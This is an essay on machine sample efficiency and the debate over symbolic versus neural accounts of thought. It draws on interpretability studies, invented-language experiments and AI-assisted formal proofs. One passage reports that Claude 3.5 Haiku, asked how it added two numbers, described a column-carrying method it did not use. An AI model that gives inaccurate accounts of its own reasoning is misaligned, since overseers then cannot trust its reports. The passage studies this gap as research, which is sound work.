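Training on a great deal of data may still cost little for each use of the trained model. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel imagines a person who has to read every public repository on GitHub, the software-sharing site, before becoming a competent programmer. Nobody would pay to train her, since she would spend most of her life studying and could then work on only one project at a time. A company can train a model this way because the training can run on many chips at once and the model can then serve billions of sessions.

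Suppose a machine needs M hours of experience to learn a skill and a person needs H. If N people would otherwise have to learn it separately, the machine uses less experience in total when

M < N × H

If training Waymo's cars takes 8 million hours of driving and training a person takes 50, training the cars takes as many hours as training 160,000 people. For more drivers than that, training one system takes fewer hours than training each driver separately. The calculation assumes that an hour of experience costs the same for both and ignores the cost of the cars and computers. It also assumes that the cars and the people end up equally skilled, which they do not. But it shows how a learner can be 160,000 times less efficient than a person and still be worth training.

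By the same inequality, poor sample efficiency becomes expensive when few people need the knowledge or when it changes often. If only 20 people at a law firm need to know how its clients like their contracts, a machine has to learn this from less than 20 times the experience a new employee would need. If the clients' preferences change every year, the firm has to pay for the training again. Most jobs mix common skills with such local knowledge, so a model may handle much of the work easily and still be costly to train for the rest.

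Patel expects demand for human software engineers to be higher in 2028 than it is now, partly because their work involves so many unfamiliar problems and partly because AI will make them more productive. He says AI companies hope to avoid AI's difficulty with unfamiliar problems by first automating AI research, a skill worth almost any expense to train, and then having the automated researchers find a way for AI to learn from less data.

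## Whether symbols are parts of the mind or a description of it

People pass on most of what they know in sentences, equations and programs, which are all combinations of symbols. Some researchers think that thought itself also works by combining symbols. In their view, this is why a person can learn a rule from a few examples and apply it to new cases. If they are right, a learner with a built-in symbolic system might need much less data than one that had to develop the same abilities from experience.

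People often confuse three claims in this dispute:

1. Minds run on symbols. When someone thinks that John loves Mary, her brain contains separate items that stand for John, Mary and loving, and it combines them by rules.
2. Symbols describe the problems that minds solve. Logic, for example, defines which conclusions follow from which, but a brain may reach the right conclusions without containing anything like a logical formula.
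3. Symbols are tools outside the mind, such as written numerals, that people learn to use.

Long division on paper shows that people use numerals as tools. It doesn't show that there are numerals in the brain.

### One sum at three levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. One of his examples was a cash register. Suppose it adds 36 and 59.

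The computational level covers what the register computes and why. Here the register computes a sum, 95. Addition suits a shop because the total shouldn't depend on the order of the items, and a free item shouldn't change it. The algorithmic level covers how the register represents numbers and what steps it takes. It might store decimal digits and add them column by column, first adding 6 and 9 to get 15, recording the 5 and carrying the 1, then adding 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9. Another register could reach 95 in binary. The implementation level covers the physical parts. In an old register, a toothed wheel that passes nine pushes the next wheel forward by one. In a modern register, transistors do the same job.

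Symbols could correctly describe the problem a mind solves, at the computational level, even if the mind does not run on symbols at the algorithmic level. A language model illustrates the difference. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another determined from the 6 and the 9 that the last digit must be 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1. Addition correctly describes what the model computed, even though the model did not use the column method it reported.

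### The argument from systematic thought

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn gave the best-known argument for symbols inside the mind in 1988. Step by step, it runs:

1. Anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this systematicity.
2. People can also understand and produce any number of sentences they have never met, at least in principle. This is productivity.
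3. Neither ability is a coincidence. Nobody has found a normal speaker who understands only one of the two sentences about John and Mary, and a theory of the mind should explain why.
4. A symbolic system explains it. Such a system represents the first sentence as loves(John, Mary), which it builds from three parts by a rule. The same parts and the same rule also give loves(Mary, John).
5. A neural network need not contain such parts, so it could handle one sentence without the other.
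6. Minds therefore have a symbolic system. If the brain is a neural network, it is one that implements a symbolic system.

The conclusion allows for neural networks only as the hardware. According to *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025), the two men regarded a network's internal states in that role as "irrelevant for psychological theory".

Systematic behaviour alone cannot answer this argument. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with only four sentences, which relate *a* to *a*, *a* to *b*, *b* to *a* and *b* to *b*. A mind could store all four as a list and use them perfectly. But a mind could equally store a list of only three, so the list doesn't explain why every speaker has all four. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) also distinguishes a system that behaves systematically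 from one whose internal representations are systematic.

The premise that symbols explain systematicity needs a qualification, because symbols make systematic thought the simplest arrangement but not the only possible one. A designer could write a symbolic grammar that allows John to love but doesn't allow anyone to love John. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this, but point out that the designer would have to add a special rule to do so.

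### Variables, rules and a language of thought

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had made the broader claim in 1976 that a physical symbol system has the "necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They described such a system as a machine that contains physical patterns, combines them into larger expressions, and has processes for creating, changing and interpreting those expressions. Their 1956 program, Logic Theorist, had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics.

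"Sufficient" means that a large enough symbol system could be intelligent if organised properly. "Necessary" means that any intelligent system will prove to be a symbol system when researchers examine it closely. Language models look like counterexamples to the necessity claim, since nobody designed them to work with rules and expressions, but a supporter of the hypothesis can reply that researchers have not yet examined them closely enough. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute unless researchers agree on how to recognise symbols inside a network.

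Marcus made a more testable case in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He argued that minds need variables, which are placeholders that can stand for anything, and rules that apply to whatever fills them. He trained simple networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers such as 0010 and 1010. People who see these examples expect 1111 to give 1111, but the networks output 1110. The last digit had been 0 in every example, so the unit for that digit had been trained to produce 0. Each unit had its own connections, so what the other units had learned about copying a 1 did not transfer to it.

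Marcus and colleagues also reported in 1999 that infants can learn such rules. Seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to three-syllable sequences in the pattern ABA, such as "ga ti ga". The researchers then played them sequences of new syllables, some in the same pattern ("wo fe wo") and some in the pattern ABB ("wo fe fe"). Fifteen of the 16 infants listened longer to the unfamiliar pattern. Because all the test syllables were new, the infants could not have relied on memory for particular sounds.

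The fullest modern defence of a language of thought is *The best game in town* (2023), by Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum. A language of thought is an inner code with its own grammar, distinct from any spoken language. Thoughts in this code have separate parts, and a part stays the same whatever role it plays. The code also has equivalents of "not" and "or", concepts that do not depend on how things look, and a clear division between a property and the thing that has it. The same thought can be used in many kinds of inference. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that these features occur together in vision, in infants and in animals.

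Some evidence comes from a game with four cups. The experimenter hides one reward in cup A or B and another in C or D, then shows the child that A is empty. A child who only avoids the empty cup should pick B a third of the time, since three cups remain. A child who reasons "A or B, not A, therefore B" should always pick B. Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey found in 2016 that children aged three and over tended to choose B, while those aged two and a half did not. Baboons have passed a similar test, so the ability does not depend on speech.

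This is evidence for reasoning without spoken language, but weaker evidence for inner symbols. An animal could choose correctly without any equivalent of "or" if it started with an equal expectation of finding a reward in A and B, then shifted all of it to B when A turned out to be empty.

### The same signs in networks

Griffiths, Lake, McCoy, Pavlick and Webb accept that symbols used to be the best explanation for such abilities, but argue that this is no longer so because neural networks now show the three main signs that people took as evidence of symbols. Networks combine familiar ideas in new ways, as when a language model writes a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes. They are also productive. About 67% of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure not found in its training text. And with the right earlier training, they can learn rules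 from a few examples.

Griffiths and colleagues conclude that if a neural network can produce the same behaviour, the behaviour is not good evidence that people have symbols at the algorithmic level. Symbols would still describe, at the computational level, the problem that the brain's network has learned to solve approximately. The researchers also allow that networks may produce this behaviour by implementing a symbolic system, which further research on the networks' internal workings could show.

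Griffiths and colleagues concede that neural networks show these humanlike abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems generated, including language, code and mathematics. They also concede that networks trained on about as much data as a child gets do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. The networks may therefore have acquired from trillions of tokens what people have from the start. That would fit the view that inner symbols help explain human efficiency.

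The concession does not prove that view, because language could have a symbolic form for other reasons. In 2008 Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith asked people to learn random names for moving coloured shapes. Each person's answers became the next person's lessons. In the version of the experiment that removed duplicate names, the names had developed separate parts for colour, shape and movement after ten rounds, although nobody had designed them on purpose. Regular languages are easier to learn from incomplete examples, so they survive being passed on. However, the participants already spoke a language with regular parts and may have carried that habit over.

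Showing that a network could produce a behaviour also does not show that the brain produces it in the same way. Popescu-Belis (2026), in *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language*, regards language models as a poor model of human language because they differ so much from people in their structure, their training and the amount of text they need. People who reject inner symbols therefore need evidence from brains as well as from language models, though this does not make the older argument for symbols succeed.

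### A network that learns invented languages

Griffiths and colleagues rely partly on an experiment that Lake and Marco Baroni published in *Nature* in 2023. Lake and Baroni gave 25 people a few examples of an invented language. Some words stood for coloured circles, and others were instructions, such as "repeat the last circle three times". The people then had to interpret new combinations of these words.

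Lake and Baroni trained the network, a small transformer, on a long series of such languages, each with different meanings, and on people's answers. For each new language, the network received the examples as input, and its weights stayed fixed.

| Task | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting new combinations | 81% | 82% |
| Combinations with longer answers than any in the examples | 73% | 78% |

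GPT-4 scored 58%. The small network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as giving one circle for every word. Lake and Baroni concluded that they had met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

Lake and Baroni trained a version of the network to give only correct answers and described it as perfectly systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas disagree. They tested it on 100 new phrases in the same kind of language. The network interpreted 51 of them correctly in every version of the language, 24 in only some versions, and 25 in none.

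They then examined one phrase closely. With the examples in their original order, the network gave the intended answer 46% of the time. Lake suggested that the order might be the problem, and shuffling the examples raised the score to 64%. Accuracy also depended on the colour. In the original order, it was 62% when the phrase tested a word for green and 16% for yellow, although the same rules apply to all colours.

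The clearest failure involved repetition. The training instructions always produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn a new word for repeating something three times, but not one for repeating it nine times or only once. Limited memory might explain the failure at nine, but it cannot explain the failure at one. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any instructions that produced four circles, it could not reliably handle four either, even though its training included three and five.

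Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on the new phrases, and people might also have found some of them hard. But it is hard to believe that an adult who understands "repeat it three times" would fail at "say it once". The experiment is good evidence that practice can make a network much more systematic, but the failures strongly suggest that this network had not learned general rules. In any case, the equal scores are weak evidence about learning efficiency, because people, unlike the network, did the task without first practising on a long series of similar languages.

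### What researchers find inside networks

Researchers can look for symbols directly inside a network, which they cannot yet do in the same detail with a brain. The search is difficult partly because a network represents everything as vectors, or lists of numbers. Suppose it represents "cats" as (1, 0) and "dogs" as (0, 1). Adding the two gives (1, 1) whether cats are chasing dogs or dogs are chasing cats.

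Paul Smolensky set out to show that neural networks could meet Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, and he published a solution in 1990. He multiplied the vector for each word by a vector for its role. If the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (0, 1), each combination of word and role fills a different cell of a grid.

| Sentence | Cats as subject | Cats as object | Dogs as subject | Dogs as object |
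|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cats chase dogs" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "Dogs chase cats" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Smolensky offered this as a way to design networks. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), including Smolensky, report that ordinary networks develop something similar through training. They fitted a formula of this kind to a network's internal vectors, then replaced the vectors with the formula's output and ran the rest of the network. If the network still gave the right answer, the formula had captured the information the network was using.

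With small networks trained to copy, reverse or rearrange lists of letters, the answers remained correct at least 97% of the time on average. A formula that ignored the order of the letters failed for these networks, but it worked well for networks trained to put letters in alphabetical order, where the original order doesn't matter. This is a useful check that the method does not find structure everywhere.

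McCoy and colleagues also found such structure in seven large language models, and they were able to edit it. After giving a model the sentence "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they changed the role of "clever" in the model's internal vectors, and the model continued as though the lawyer were the clever one. These results concern the format in which networks hold information. McCoy and colleagues do not claim to have found the steps that produce that format, and they had to supply the list of possible roles themselves.

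In 2025 Yukang Yang and colleagues reported that language models complete patterns such as ABA in three stages. Some components convert the words into abstract variables, others predict which variable comes next, and a final group finds the word that variable stands for. This process is close to what Marcus said minds must do.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked where such variables come from. They trained networks from scratch on the patterns that Marcus played to infants. Each problem gave one complete example of ABA or ABB and the first two items of another, and the network had to supply the last item. To test whether a network represented the rule separately from the words, they took its average internal activity for each rule and swapped one for the other, leaving the words unchanged. The swap "flipped" the network's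 answer if the answer changed to the one the other rule required.

| What Li and Webb varied | Little variety | Much variety |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: almost no flips | 100,000: 100% flipped |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words: no flips | 500 words: nearly 100% |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 2 rules: 5% | 10 rules: 95% |
| Share of words that always played the same role | All: almost no flips | None: 98% |

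Architecture mattered much less. A plain network with no attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier words, also reached 100%. At 24 problems a step, it took about 40,000 training steps, or roughly a million problems, to reach its best accuracy, compared with 20,000 steps, or half a million problems, for the transformer. Marcus's infants heard only two minutes of syllables, but they had already been listening to people for seven months, so the difference between them and the networks does not show that they were born with variables.

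One of Li and Webb's networks comes close to a kind of mind that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought did not exist, one that understands "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John". It had a small vocabulary, and in training each word appeared in only one role, A or B. It handled new problems of the same kind well but failed when the words changed roles. This supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's premise that nothing about a neural network guarantees systematic thought. But it also suggests another explanation of why people think systematically, which is that children hear the same names in many different roles.

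The networks in these experiments were small, and they applied the rule differently from the large models that Yang and colleagues studied. A large model can also combine several methods. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) examined nine language models on ten tasks that required remembering which things went together. If a text says that Ines has the key and Omar has the map, a model can find Omar's object by looking for the second pair, by following a link from the name "Omar", or by following a pointer to "map" itself. The models used a mixture of all three, whereas a programmer would normally write one rule.

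Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that models that process images distinguish objects by giving each an index based on its position. When a model confuses a red square and a blue circle with a blue square and a red circle, the cause is often a failure of these indices. The errors are therefore evidence both that the models use the indices and that the indices are unreliable.

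### Reworded and longer problems

A program that follows a rule should do equally well whatever words or numbers it receives. Language models have often failed this test. In 2023 McCoy and other colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which a cipher had shifted every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The shift was equally easy to reverse in both cases, so the model must have relied partly on what sentences usually look like.

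Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested analogies such as "if *abcd* becomes *abce*, what does *ijkl* become?" They also scrambled the alphabet, so that a different letter followed each one. People's scores fell much less than those of GPT models. Webb and two colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it performed about as well as people. The model could apparently work out the analogy but could not do the counting on its own.

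Longer problems led to a similar exchange in 2025. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave language models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models solved small versions but failed completely once there were more than about ten discs. Alex Lawsen replied that the researchers had asked for every move. A puzzle with *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen discs take 32,767, more than the models had room to write. When asked for a program that would print the moves instead, the models wrote a correct one.

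Lack of room explains the failures with fifteen discs better than the failures with ten, since ten discs take only 1,023 moves. But a learner can know a rule and still slip. If each move is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of 1,023 correct moves in a row is 0.999¹⁰²³, or about 36%. At 99.99% per move, it is about 90%. So if a system knows the rule but applies it slightly unreliably, as most people would, we should expect its accuracy to fall steeply on long problems.

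Griffiths and colleagues point out that both people and language models are more likely to accept an invalid argument when they believe its conclusion. If this sensitivity to content shows that a model has no inner symbols, it shows the same about people. Defenders of symbols usually answer that people have the right rules but limited memory and attention. That answer is reasonable, but someone defending a network can equally give it.

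### Implementing a symbolic system or approximating one

A cash register with eight wheels implements addition, even though it gives wrong answers for sums above 99,999,999. A ninth wheel would raise that limit to 999,999,999. A printed table of every sum up to 99 + 99 gives the right answers within its range, but it contains no procedure for adding and can be extended only by printing more sums.

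The difference shows when someone interferes with the steps. If a mechanic moves the carry in the register from 0 to 1, the tens digit of the answer rises by one, just as the rules of column addition predict. In general, a network implements a symbolic system if there is a way of reading symbols from its internal state such that

symbols read after a step = the rule applied to the symbols read before it

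and the equation still holds when researchers change the state themselves. Atticus Geiger and colleagues have developed this idea under the name of causal abstraction. The way of reading the symbols has to be simple. Otherwise the decoder could do all the work, and almost any network would pass.

By this standard, Li and Webb's networks with varied training implement at least one variable, since swapping the rule changed the answer in the predicted way. McCoy and colleagues' edit to "clever" is similar evidence from a large model. Lake and Baroni's network only approximates its rules, because it fails where the rules are simple and memory is not a limit. Claude 3.5 Haiku does not implement column addition, because it has no carry to change.

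Whole language models probably do some of each. They contain parts that work like variables, alongside estimates and shortcuts that are not part of formal logic. This supports Fodor and Pylyshyn more than many of their critics expected, since networks that have to handle varied data do seem to develop symbol-like parts. But Fodor and Pylyshyn thought of a symbolic system as the mind's basic architecture, whereas in these networks training produces it. It may be missing for subjects on which the training data had little variety.

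### Written reasoning and code as tools

People often can't follow long chains of rules in their heads, so they write the steps down. The psychologist McClelland, in *Capturing advanced human cognitive abilities with deep neural networks*, argues that networks will have to learn to use human inventions such as writing to match the thinking of scientists and mathematicians. On this view, some of what a mathematician can do depends on writing things down, so the brain alone can't account for all of it.

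Writing helps a language model partly because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and so can perform only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next token. If it writes an intermediate result, it can read that result and continue from there. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that, under certain idealised assumptions, a transformer that answers at once can solve only a restricted class of problems. They also showed that if it first writes enough intermediate steps, it can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length.

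Tools can also reduce how much a learner has to learn. There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. To multiply any pair with the written method, a person needs to learn only the 100 products of single digits and a short procedure, which also works for longer numbers. Such methods, like textbooks, account for some of people's efficiency at school subjects.

*Achieving AGI Intelligently* argues for giving AI more structure. It describes written reasoning and the software around language models as structure outside the model, and predicts that the next advances will come from putting structure inside. Both kinds may be useful, but outside structure has some practical advantages. A program runs the same way every time, and people can read it, correct it and share it.

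### Proofs in words and proofs in code

Mathematics is the best place to compare the two, because AI systems have tackled the same kinds of problem in both ordinary language and formal symbols. A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so small that a computer can check each one against fixed rules. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its kernel, the small program that checks them, is a symbolic system in the strictest sense.

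The early successes combined networks with symbolic programs. In DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024), a symbolic program derived every conclusion that followed from a diagram. When this didn't solve the problem, a language model suggested a new point or line to add. The symbolic program solved 14 of 30 olympiad problems alone and 25 with the language model's suggestions. AlphaProof, from the same year, learned through reinforcement learning to write proofs in Lean, which checked its attempts.

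| System | How it worked | Result at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 (2024) | Formal proofs, after people had translated the problems | 28 of 42 points, with up to three days on one problem |
| Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind (2025) | Ordinary language throughout | 35 of 42 points, within the contest's time limit |
| Harmonic's Aristotle (2025) | Plans in ordinary language and proofs in Lean | Five of six problems |

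By 2025 general language models could therefore do as well without a proof checker as other systems did with one. In October 2026 OpenAI went further, giving an internal model about 4,000 open problems and releasing results on 372 of them (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). The model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average effort at about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service.

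These results are strong evidence against the idea that engineers must build in a symbolic reasoner to achieve advanced reasoning. They don't rule out that training produced symbols inside the model. The model also used symbols as tools, since it wrote its arguments in words and formulas. Its training data included a great deal of human mathematics, the kind of data that Griffiths and colleagues' concession is about.

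Proofs in ordinary language can contain mistakes, though. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for new mathematics. For the 42% of results that came with Lean proofs, a reader who trusts Lean and agrees with how the problem is stated in it doesn't need to follow the argument.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, relied on Lean to an extreme degree. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a description of an expert guiding the model through months of repeated work, in contrast to OpenAI's single prompts. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis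 passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge began in an easier mathematical setting, then moved to another where he thought he could combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a key suggestion near the end.

The next day, mathematicians and programmers confirmed the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they checked: the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, the code compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accept every step. Only the first check required knowledge of number theory, and none required understanding the proof.

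Mathematicians are still trying to understand the proof. An ordinary written version would take about 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide written with the help of AI, reduces the central step to thirteen statements but does not yet prove them.

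A proof checker supports the claim that symbols describe the problem, because the rules of logic define what counts as a correct proof regardless of what kind of mind finds it. It is also a very good example of a symbolic tool, but it provides little evidence that minds work by manipulating symbols. If understanding a proof meant only going through its formal steps, a checker would understand proofs better than any mathematician does. Defenders of a language of thought don't have to accept this conclusion, because they claim that thoughts have parts and a grammar, not that people think in a formal language like Lean.

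The two ways of doing AI mathematics are also becoming harder to separate, because models can now translate ordinary proofs into formal ones. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into about 13 million lines of code, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours. When the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a proof spread over tens of thousands of pages, it found 96 errors, all minor and correctable, in 47 published papers. A network can now look for an argument in ordinary language, where it has the most human mathematics to learn from, and then use a symbolic system to check it.
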